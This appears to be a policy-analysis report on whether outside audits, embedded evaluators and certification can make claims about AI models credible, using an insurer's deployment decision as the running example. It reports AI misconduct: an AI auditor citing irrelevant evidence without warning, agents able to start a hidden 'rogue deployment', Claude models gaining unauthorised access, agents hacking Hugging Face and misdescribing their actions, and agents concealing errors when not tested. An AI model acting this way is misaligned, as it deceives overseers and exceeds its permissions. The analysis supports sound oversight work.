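An auditor also has to report what it finds in a model's activations, and the report can misstate that evidence. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, studied this with 60 passages from laws and policy documents on AI. An AI auditor wrote ten reports on each passage, 600 in all, with different supporting evidence each time. Some of the evidence was internal, such as sparse autoencoder features that became active when another model read the passage. Human reviewers wrote their own briefs on the passages without seeing the reports, then scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better in every column except the last.

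| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts and notes from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Internal evidence alone made the reports less useful and less closely tied to the text. Adding it to the extracts made the reports slightly more useful, though Yoo cautions that those reports also drew on far more material, about 23 items compared with three.

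In the last row, Yoo gave the AI auditor internal evidence from a different passage without telling it. Of the 60 reports, 39 scored at least 4 for correctness while misusing the evidence badly, and only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The AI auditor could read the passage itself, so it often reached the right conclusion and then cited irrelevant internal evidence to support it. It cited almost as many items of evidence per report from the wrong passage (9.65) as from the right one (10.13). The number of references to a model's internals therefore doesn't show whether they support the conclusion.

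The models in this study were very small. The AI auditor had 7 billion parameters, and the model it received evidence about had 2 billion. A stronger auditor might have noticed the mismatch, and Yoo did not test whether human auditors would make the same mistake. But the task was also easy, because the answer was in the passage. An auditor asking whether an agent knowingly made up a price comparison has no such text to check, so evidence from the wrong session could lead to a wrong conclusion as well as a bad citation.

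Developers could test their own reports in the same way. Anthropic, for example, could rerun the analysis behind the ten patterns in the Fable 5.1 card using descriptions of activations from other sessions, and count how many of the patterns the Claude investigator still reports. If it reported nearly as many, the patterns would come more from the transcripts, or from the investigator's expectations, than from the activations. This check would take little work, and it would test the third condition, that a faulty model would be less likely to yield a reassuring finding.

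The insurer should ask an auditor for the result of such a check, because access alone doesn't determine how much a clean report lowers the chance of a fault. Of the 950 models with clean behavioural records, 150 (15.8%) were faulty. Suppose an auditor examines their activations with a scan that passes 95% of sound models. If the scan passes 30% of faulty ones, a pass lowers the chance of a fault to 5.6%, and the insurer should deploy. If the faulty models conceal errors in a way the scan wasn't trained to detect, and 80% of them pass, the chance is 13.6%, which is barely low enough to deploy. If the auditor would have written the same report whatever the activations contained, the chance stays at 15.8%, and the insurer should keep its human adjusters. The auditor could truthfully report full access to the weights in all three cases.

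## What have auditors been allowed to see?

Outside auditors have rarely had that much access to a commercial model. The fullest public record comes from METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times since October 2025. These reviews concern catastrophic risks, such as a model secretly working against its developer, and METR did not try to judge whether an agent would keep honest business records. But an insurer can learn from them what a developer lets an outsider see and how much of it the outsider may publish.

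### Reviews of Anthropic's reports up to May 2026

In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that a model would sabotage, or deliberately undermine, its developer's work. Anthropic gave METR nonpublic evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. METR also considered its own earlier measurements of what Claude models could do. Documents and interviews are good evidence if the people who supply them are candid. METR said at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

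In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic let METR read an unredacted copy, so METR could judge whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable. The other evidence METR lists is the system card, outside research and its own tests of the model's abilities. METR reviewed a first version of the report and then a revised one, and published both reviews with an account of how they differed. In both October and March, it broadly accepted Anthropic's rating of the risk as very low but criticised parts of the argument.

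The May 2026 review dealt with the danger that a model could automate research and development. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 doing so was very low. METR agreed, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field in the months since its release. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on Anthropic's report alone.

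Anthropic's evidence included a survey of its staff about their use of the model, which had 16 respondents according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all given the same answer, as many as 17% of all staff might have disagreed. METR also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". The mistake was small, but a customer who had only the summary could not have found it. Anthropic's report also relied on internal test suites and other nonpublic evidence, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

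An insurer told only that "METR agrees" would not have known whether METR found the developer's evidence convincing or set it aside and reached the same conclusion in another way.

### Four companies' internal models

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), also published in May, examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against those companies. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and could read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which of their nonpublic evidence METR could publish, but they had no editorial control. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, the companies had held back nothing important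 to its conclusions.

The main conclusion, as summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge. All four companies gave METR, an outsider, this access, and it then published a conclusion that flattered none of them. This is some evidence that METR can report bad news.

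An insurer learns less about its own agent from these tests, because METR tested the companies' internal models, which may differ from the model that answers the insurer's requests. An auditor who reads a chain of thought sees more than a customer usually does, but sees only text and not the activations. A model's text can disagree with its internal state, as the invented test results in Anthropic's browser-game case illustrate.

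### A review that Anthropic could veto

On 20 October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review of Anthropic's August argument about misalignment, which includes Claim 3.4. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part, but did neither. METR made small changes to wording and method after Anthropic's comments, but kept all its conclusions.

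METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It attributed little of this to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR more pessimistic about the company's monitoring than the public evidence alone would have.

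METR's reason for agreeing matters to the insurer because an agent needs very little capability to write that it phoned a garage when it did not. A low-risk verdict that depends on limited capability is therefore no reason to expect honest file notes. METR's doubts about the evidence on misalignment are more relevant to the insurer's question than its overall verdict.

A veto does harm by hiding some reviews from customers, even if the published ones are accurate. Suppose a developer invites several auditors, each of whom runs an independent scan like the one in the insurer's example, and vetoes every report of a failure. A customer who sees one published pass is in the same position as if the developer had run several scans itself and reported the best. With four auditors, the insurer should not deploy. If the developer had to announce each review before it began, customers would at least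 notice when one wasn't published.

### Published conclusions and redacted evidence

METR spent its longest stay at Anthropic assessing how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

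Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR could publish its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are but cannot fill them. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. A second opinion would have been most useful on this evidence, but readers have to accept METR's judgement of it.

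A developer's public wording can differ from what an auditor reads. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate of just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

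Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate, so it was not false, but an insurer has good reason to dislike this kind of sentence. A developer might privately estimate the chance of a fault at 14%, just under the insurer's limit, and think a higher figure quite possible. It could still truthfully write that its best estimate was "below one in seven". The insurer would then deploy for an average gain of 0.2 units, without knowing how close it was to a loss. An auditor who has seen the private figure can warn the insurer, unless the developer redacts the warning.

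In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had given METR a private version of the report and a large amount of other data. A customer with only the public version would have struggled to reach the same view.

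### Has anyone rerun an interpretability analysis?

As far as the published record shows, no outside auditor has rerun any of the interpretability analyses behind Anthropic's claims. METR describes using documents, staff answers, surveys, company data and tests of model behavior as evidence. It does not describe training a probe on Claude's activations or repeating one of Anthropic's steering experiments. METR relied on the developer's account of any white-box findings that it used in its conclusions. So the second of the five conditions, that someone else can repeat the analysis, is still unmet for the findings that an insurer would most like to use.

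METR had little need to repeat the interpretability work for its own purposes. It accepted Anthropic's ratings largely because the models could not yet do enough harm, which it could test without looking inside them. An auditor acting for the insurer would have different priorities, because the insurer is asking about honesty.

Repeating even a few of a developer's analyses would be a useful check. Suppose that two of the ten patterns in Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card would not replicate. An auditor who picked three of the ten at random and repeated the analysis would have a 53% chance of picking at least one of the two. Anthropic could not predict which three, so it would have reason to be careful with all ten. The auditor would need access to the material behind the card and permission to publish the result.

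The nearest thing to outside interpretability work is a project at OpenAI, described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goodfire, an interpretability company, will place researchers inside OpenAI to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The project may well make OpenAI's models safer, but whether it gives customers evidence depends on what Goodfire publishes and whether the results concern a model that customers can use.

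### Employee-like access

Auditors may soon be able to do more. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

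*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions, only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories.

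These terms are better for readers than those of the 5 November assessment, under which Anthropic could redact anything nonpublic. For interpretability, much depends on how Anthropic interprets the word "architecture". A full description of a probe includes the layer it reads from and the length of the list of numbers it receives, which are both part of the model's architecture. If Anthropic redacted these details, METR could still write that it had repeated the analysis and got the same result, but another researcher could not repeat it from the description. METR's right to comment would help, since an insurer could at least read whether METR thought the redaction was reasonable.

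According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said at a conference on the day of the announcement that reproducing a test may require a model's weights. She added that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the harness, the software that turns the model into an agent. The insurer's claims agent also has a harness, possibly written by a vendor that METR has never dealt with. METR could confirm every finding about the model without learning how the harness summarises the agent's work for the file.

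OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme that followed appears much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe their terms in enough detail to compare them with METR's at Anthropic.

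| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | About that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, and selected internal tests |
| What the developer can keep out of the report | Material in categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Nonpublic information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
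| What the auditor may say about the limits | Whether it considers each redaction justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether the limits affected its conclusions |

Mowshowitz quotes a further restriction on Apollo Research, which cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers would then know there is a gap to ask about, which they can't learn from an ordinary system card.

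Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, and it will give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It may not publish results about internal-only models, but this does little harm to an insurer, which uses a released model that Transluce may report on. In this respect, a six-week pilot with modest access could be more useful to customers than a deeper study of models they cannot buy.

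The right to describe limits has already had some effect. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. If the study can't settle these questions, an insurer should not change its estimate of the chance of a fault. Without this disclosure, a customer might have taken the audit's existence alone, or a report with no alarming findings, as a good sign.

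### Is METR independent enough?

Some critics think embedding METR in Anthropic achieves very little. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. As evidence of closeness, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw.

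METR's finances are partial evidence of its independence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR lives on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But AI companies give it access and free use of their models, which it needs for its research. Anthropic's own criteria say that an evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally, and METR could hardly do this work without that access. Its published verdicts are better evidence of independence. A reviewer that wanted mainly to please Anthropic would not have called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and "far from adequate" in October, or told readers in November how much the company had redacted. Friendship might still soften a judgement in ways that no reader can see, especially where the evidence is ambiguous.

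An embedded team has too many transcripts to read itself, so it has to rely on samples and on AI tools, some of which come from the company it is examining. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The widest version of the search covered about 481 million transcripts, of which a first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to read. If six people each read 100 transcripts every working day for eleven weeks, they would read 33,000, or less than 0.4% of those selected.

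Yet the same episode shows that even the prospect of an outside reader can be useful. Anthropic had found three incidents in its original search of roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, before METR had read anything, the company was assembling transcripts for it and noticed a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

Gyges's remaining point, that Anthropic can end the arrangement, is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot send its examiners away. The best reply is that a dismissal would be public and embarrassing, and that METR also works with other developers, so no single company can end its work. This deters a developer from removing METR over mild criticism, but it may not deter one facing a very damaging report. Anthropic seems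 to accept that goodwill is not enough. According to EconoTimes, the company aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

The insurer does not need a perfectly independent auditor. In the earlier calculation, a reported pass was worth acting on as long as the laboratory was more likely than not to report a failure honestly. Suppose the insurer thinks there is only a 60% chance that METR would report a failed scan as a failure, which seems unfairly low given its record. The chance of a fault despite a reported pass is then 13.0%, still low enough to deploy. The bigger problem is that METR has published no such scan, for concealment of errors or anything similar, so the insurer has no reported pass to consider.

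### An inquiry into a single incident

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face's systems in 2026, METR also carried out what it calls a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

An inquiry like this has an advantage over a general review because it starts from something that agents are known to have done, so investigators can compare what the agents wrote with what the logs show. A supervisor who found a forged note in a claims file would want to make the same comparison. A small team can also finish the inquiry, because the event has a beginning and an end.

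Investigators limited to one incident may notice signs of a wider problem but have no time or permission to pursue them. If the developer helps to set the scope, it can steer them away from a weak point. One incident also cannot show how common the behaviour is. An insurer that read that agents had misdescribed their actions during a hack would know this was possible, but not whether to expect it in one claim in a thousand or one in ten million.

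### The European Commission's powers

METR needs a developer's consent for all of this work, but the European Commission does not. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate serious risks to the public. It may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and may request access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Act does not mention activations, but "other technical means" is probably broad enough to cover them.

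The Commission can restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a developer, for refusing access among other reasons, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could have to pay €1.2 billion, more than a thousand times what the insurer's business is worth to it in a year. Lack of expertise need not be an obstacle, since METR already gives technical assistance to the Commission's AI Office. Researchers like those who now work at Anthropic by invitation could in principle examine a model on the Commission's authority.

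This is the strongest inspection power held by anyone outside the companies, but its purpose is not to inform customers. The Commission checks compliance with the Act and looks for large-scale risks, and a tendency to tidy up claims files might be neither a breach nor a large-scale risk. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so it could examine a model's internals thoroughly and publish very little. An insurer should pay attention if the Commission restricts a model, but should not read anything into the Commission's silence, because a model it has examined and accepted may look the same from outside as one it has never examined.

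## Would certification make the findings credible?

A certifier examines a product and publishes the result, so buyers can tell a product that passed from one that nobody examined. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US telecommunications and information agency, quotes a definition of certification as an independent body's statement that a system has met pre-existing criteria. A certifier would check the scan on the developer's computers, which the insurer can't access, and report the result in a form that a claims manager can read. If the certifier is honest and competent, its report is the verified pass from the earlier example, which lowers the insurer's estimate of the chance of a fault from 20% to 7%.

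With certification, the insurer has to trust the certifier instead of the developer, and the certifier also has commercial interests. NTIA expects voluntary certification to help buyers only if it is "sufficiently rigorous and independent". Economists have studied how certifiers can fall short in both rigor and independence.

### What a monopoly certifier reveals

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied certifiers that learn what a seller knows and then choose how much to tell buyers. In some markets, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality meets a minimum standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

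Grossman's boxes of apples can show why. Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and each apple is worth $1. If the certifier reveals the exact number, it earns the most by charging $25. Sellers with fewer than 50 apples then go without a certificate, buyers pay $25 for an uncertified box, and the certifier earns an average of $12.50 per box. Now suppose it certifies every box and reveals nothing about the contents. A certified box sells for $50, the average value. If buyers assume that a box without a certificate is empty, every seller will pay almost $50 for one, even if the box is empty. The certifier therefore earns almost four times as much as it would by revealing the number of apples.

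A certifier of AI models would have to reveal a little more, because the insurer won't deploy a model with a 20% chance of a fault. Suppose the certifier has a perfect scan and collects a fee for each certificate. It could certify all 800 sound models and 133 of the 200 faulty ones, which would keep the chance that a certified model is faulty just below the insurer's limit of 1/7. The insurer would deploy all 933 for almost no gain. If the certifier refused every faulty model, the insurer would gain 8 units per model offered.

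Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation. A seller with 90 apples wants buyers to know about all 90 and will pay a rival certifier to tell them. The developer of a sound model has less reason to do this, because the insurer either deploys the model or doesn't. If a lenient certificate is enough to make the sale, a strict one earns the developer nothing extra unless insurers pay more for safer models or require the stricter standard.

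Developers can improve their models, whereas the quality of the apples is already fixed. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) notes that when sellers can invest in quality, a certifier has to reveal information to give them a reason to do so. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001), the certifier encourages better quality, but quality remains below the level that fully informed buyers would get. A developer would have little reason to train concealment out of its model if two-thirds of faulty models received certificates anyway.

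According to *Coarse Grades*, product certifiers that award pass-or-fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact test results confidential. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the EnergyGuide label, which American law requires on large appliances, gives the actual energy use. An insurer that wants error rates will therefore probably have to ask for them.

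### When sellers choose and pay the certifier

Competition can make certifiers more lenient if the seller chooses the certifier and pays the fee. Companies usually pay the agencies that rate their bonds, so an agency that gives low ratings may lose customers. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that suggest this conflict of interest affects ratings. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and that the difference predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

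The same problem could arise with AI models. Suppose a strict certifier uses the insurer's scan and passes 95% of sound models and 30% of faulty ones. A lenient rival sets a looser threshold and passes 99% of sound models and 75% of faulty ones. If insurers can't tell the two certificates apart, every developer prefers the lenient certifier, because even a sound model is slightly more likely to pass.

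Because the two certifiers' certificates look the same, the strict certifier's work would keep its rival's certificates credible for a while. If developers moved to the rival regardless of whether their models were faulty, a certificate would remain worth acting on until about 79% of them had moved. If only those that knew their models were faulty moved, insurers should stop trusting certificates after about 150 of the 1,000 had moved. Once certificates lost their credibility, the strict certifier would lose out along with everyone else.

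### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements, since a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees and factories paid about 24,000 on average.

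The experiment covered 473 factories in two industrial regions and lasted two years. Duflo and colleagues chose about half of the factories at random and changed their audits in four ways:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
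- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

They also had engineers repeat readings at some of the other factories, to see how honestly auditors reported under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors there reported 7% of readings as above the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded it. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings were in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

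The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from a better choice of auditors. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at the others, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator punished severe violations most harshly.

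These results can be compared with *q*, the share of failed scans that developers report as passes. Under the old system, about 44% of readings were actually above the limit, and auditors reported roughly 65% of those as compliant. Under the new system, they reported about 14% of violations as compliant. If certifiers misreported failed scans at the old rate, the chance of a fault despite a certificate would be 16.1%, and the insurer should ignore the certificate. At the new rate, the chance would be 9.4%, and the insurer should act on it.

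Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed, though they have non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They argue that the changes support one another. For example, if auditors faced repeat readings but factories still chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract business. A certification scheme that copied only the easiest change might achieve much less.

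The remedy would also be harder to apply to AI. Two interpretability researchers may interpret the same activations differently, whereas two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. Random assignment would not change much either, because only a few organisations can now examine the internals of a leading AI model, compared with the 42 audit firms that took part in the first year. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman that may suit AI better, in which the person who hires the monitor secretly changes something at random, then checks whether the monitor reports it. For AI, this would mean sometimes giving the certifier a copy of the model with a planted fault.

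### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an audit could have found. Several co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor can examine | Length | Rough cost | Model internals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
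| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model through its interface, with its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | No |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial "grey-box" access, samples of training and test logs, incident records, staff | Months | $1 million or more | In part |
| AAL-3, high | Every model with white-box access, and any process or decision | Years | Several million dollars a year | Yes, with extensive interpretability research |
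| AAL-4, very high | All of this, with surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Yes |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. METR's embedded team at Anthropic already has some of what AAL-3 requires, but it has not published its own white-box analysis.

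AAL-2 would help the insurer. Auditors would repeat a sample of the developer's evaluations, look for signs that it had published only the favourable ones, and compare statistical signatures to check that the audited model is the one in service. These steps address three of the five conditions for hard evidence, provided that the sample includes interpretability analyses. But auditors at this level assume that the developer isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-3 is designed to catch most concealment, and at that level someone other than the developer must pay the auditor, as happened in Gujarat.

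An insurer could still draw the wrong conclusion from a good audit. Brundage and colleagues describe "abstraction errors", in which auditors correctly assess what they examined but misjudge the risk that matters. For example, a developer's main product might pass an audit while the insurer uses a customised version, or an audited model might behave differently once a vendor gives it new tools.

### Illinois's audits from 2028

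Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as certain kinds of incident, such as a cyberattack carried out without human oversight, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An agent that falsifies repair estimates would cause far less harm than that.

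The Act does not require the auditor to examine a model's weights or activations. The developer has to provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, which could include white-box results if the developer's framework relies on them. The auditor might then check that the developer carried out a promised analysis, but not repeat the analysis.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The Act forbids the two from having a financial interest in each other and forbids any payment that depends on the result. But an auditor may still hope for next year's contract, and Illinois does not limit how many years in a row a developer can keep the same auditor. The Act also does not provide for anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work.

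The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the developer makes the redactions and that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. But the auditor must describe its method and the kind of information it reviewed, so a customer may at least learn whether the auditor examined the model's internals. Under a draft federal bill that DLA Piper describes, the government would license and oversee the auditors, but developers would still hire them.

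### ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

A deploying firm can already ask its suppliers for two certificates. One is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and processes. According to EVS, the Estonian standards body, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system, not the model's internals. The insurer could learn from it that a developer has a procedure for dealing with faults, but not whether the claims agent has a fault.

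AIUC-1 is closer to what the insurer needs because it covers particular agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, says in *What is AIUC-1* (2026) that certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC tests the agent for faults such as invented facts and unsafe use of tools, and the audit firm checks the company's evidence against the standard. The requirements published by LatticeFlow AI include tests by outsiders, at least every three months, for harmful outputs such as deception.

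All of these tests examine behaviour. AIUC-1 assesses the underlying model mainly by checking its supplier. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, those checks cover data handling, personal information, security and compliance. They don't include examining the model's activations. An agent that recognises when it is being tested could therefore hold a valid AIUC-1 certificate and still conceal errors once deployed.

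The certificate may still be useful for other faults. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), gives the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. A tester tries to make it do so and checks that spending limits stop it. AIUC also argues, correctly, that assessing the underlying model alone can't establish whether a company properly controls the finished agent. The insurer needs evidence about both the model and the company's control of the agent.

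In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out several conflicts of interest. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The company seeking certification chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their insurance business. This gives AIUC a reason to measure risk accurately, but an insurer can also make money from a risky agent by charging a higher premium. The deploying firm would also need to know what the policy covers, because AIUC loses nothing on harm that it doesn't insure.

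AIUC-1 may gain some outside authority. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, announced a joint certification for AI systems and agents in October. Accountants have long experience with independence rules, but their involvement doesn't give anyone access to the activations of a developer's models.

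### Are there methods to certify against?

Some researchers think it is too early to discuss certification. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises this worry about talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. The companies' claims are also too vague to verify or disprove.

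Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence first. Developers could then copy one another's safety methods and find out whether they work. Scientists without a financial stake could join the debate about standards, and readers could judge whether an evaluator had done good work. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't judge its work, and a company can more easily choose a friendly evaluator.

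Cotra's argument is about the risk that humans lose control of AI, but it also applies to the insurer's problem. Researchers have no agreed test for whether an agent will conceal its mistakes. A certifier that declared a model "honest" would be giving an opinion that nobody could check, and customers might trust it more than a similar opinion from the developer.

However, a certifier can make much narrower statements today. Brundage and colleagues give the example of auditors who report that three weeks of testing through a model's interface turned up no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Even without agreement on what deception is, a certifier with access to the weights could confirm for the insurer how many claims-handling sessions a particular probe flagged, and how many copies with a planted fault it caught.

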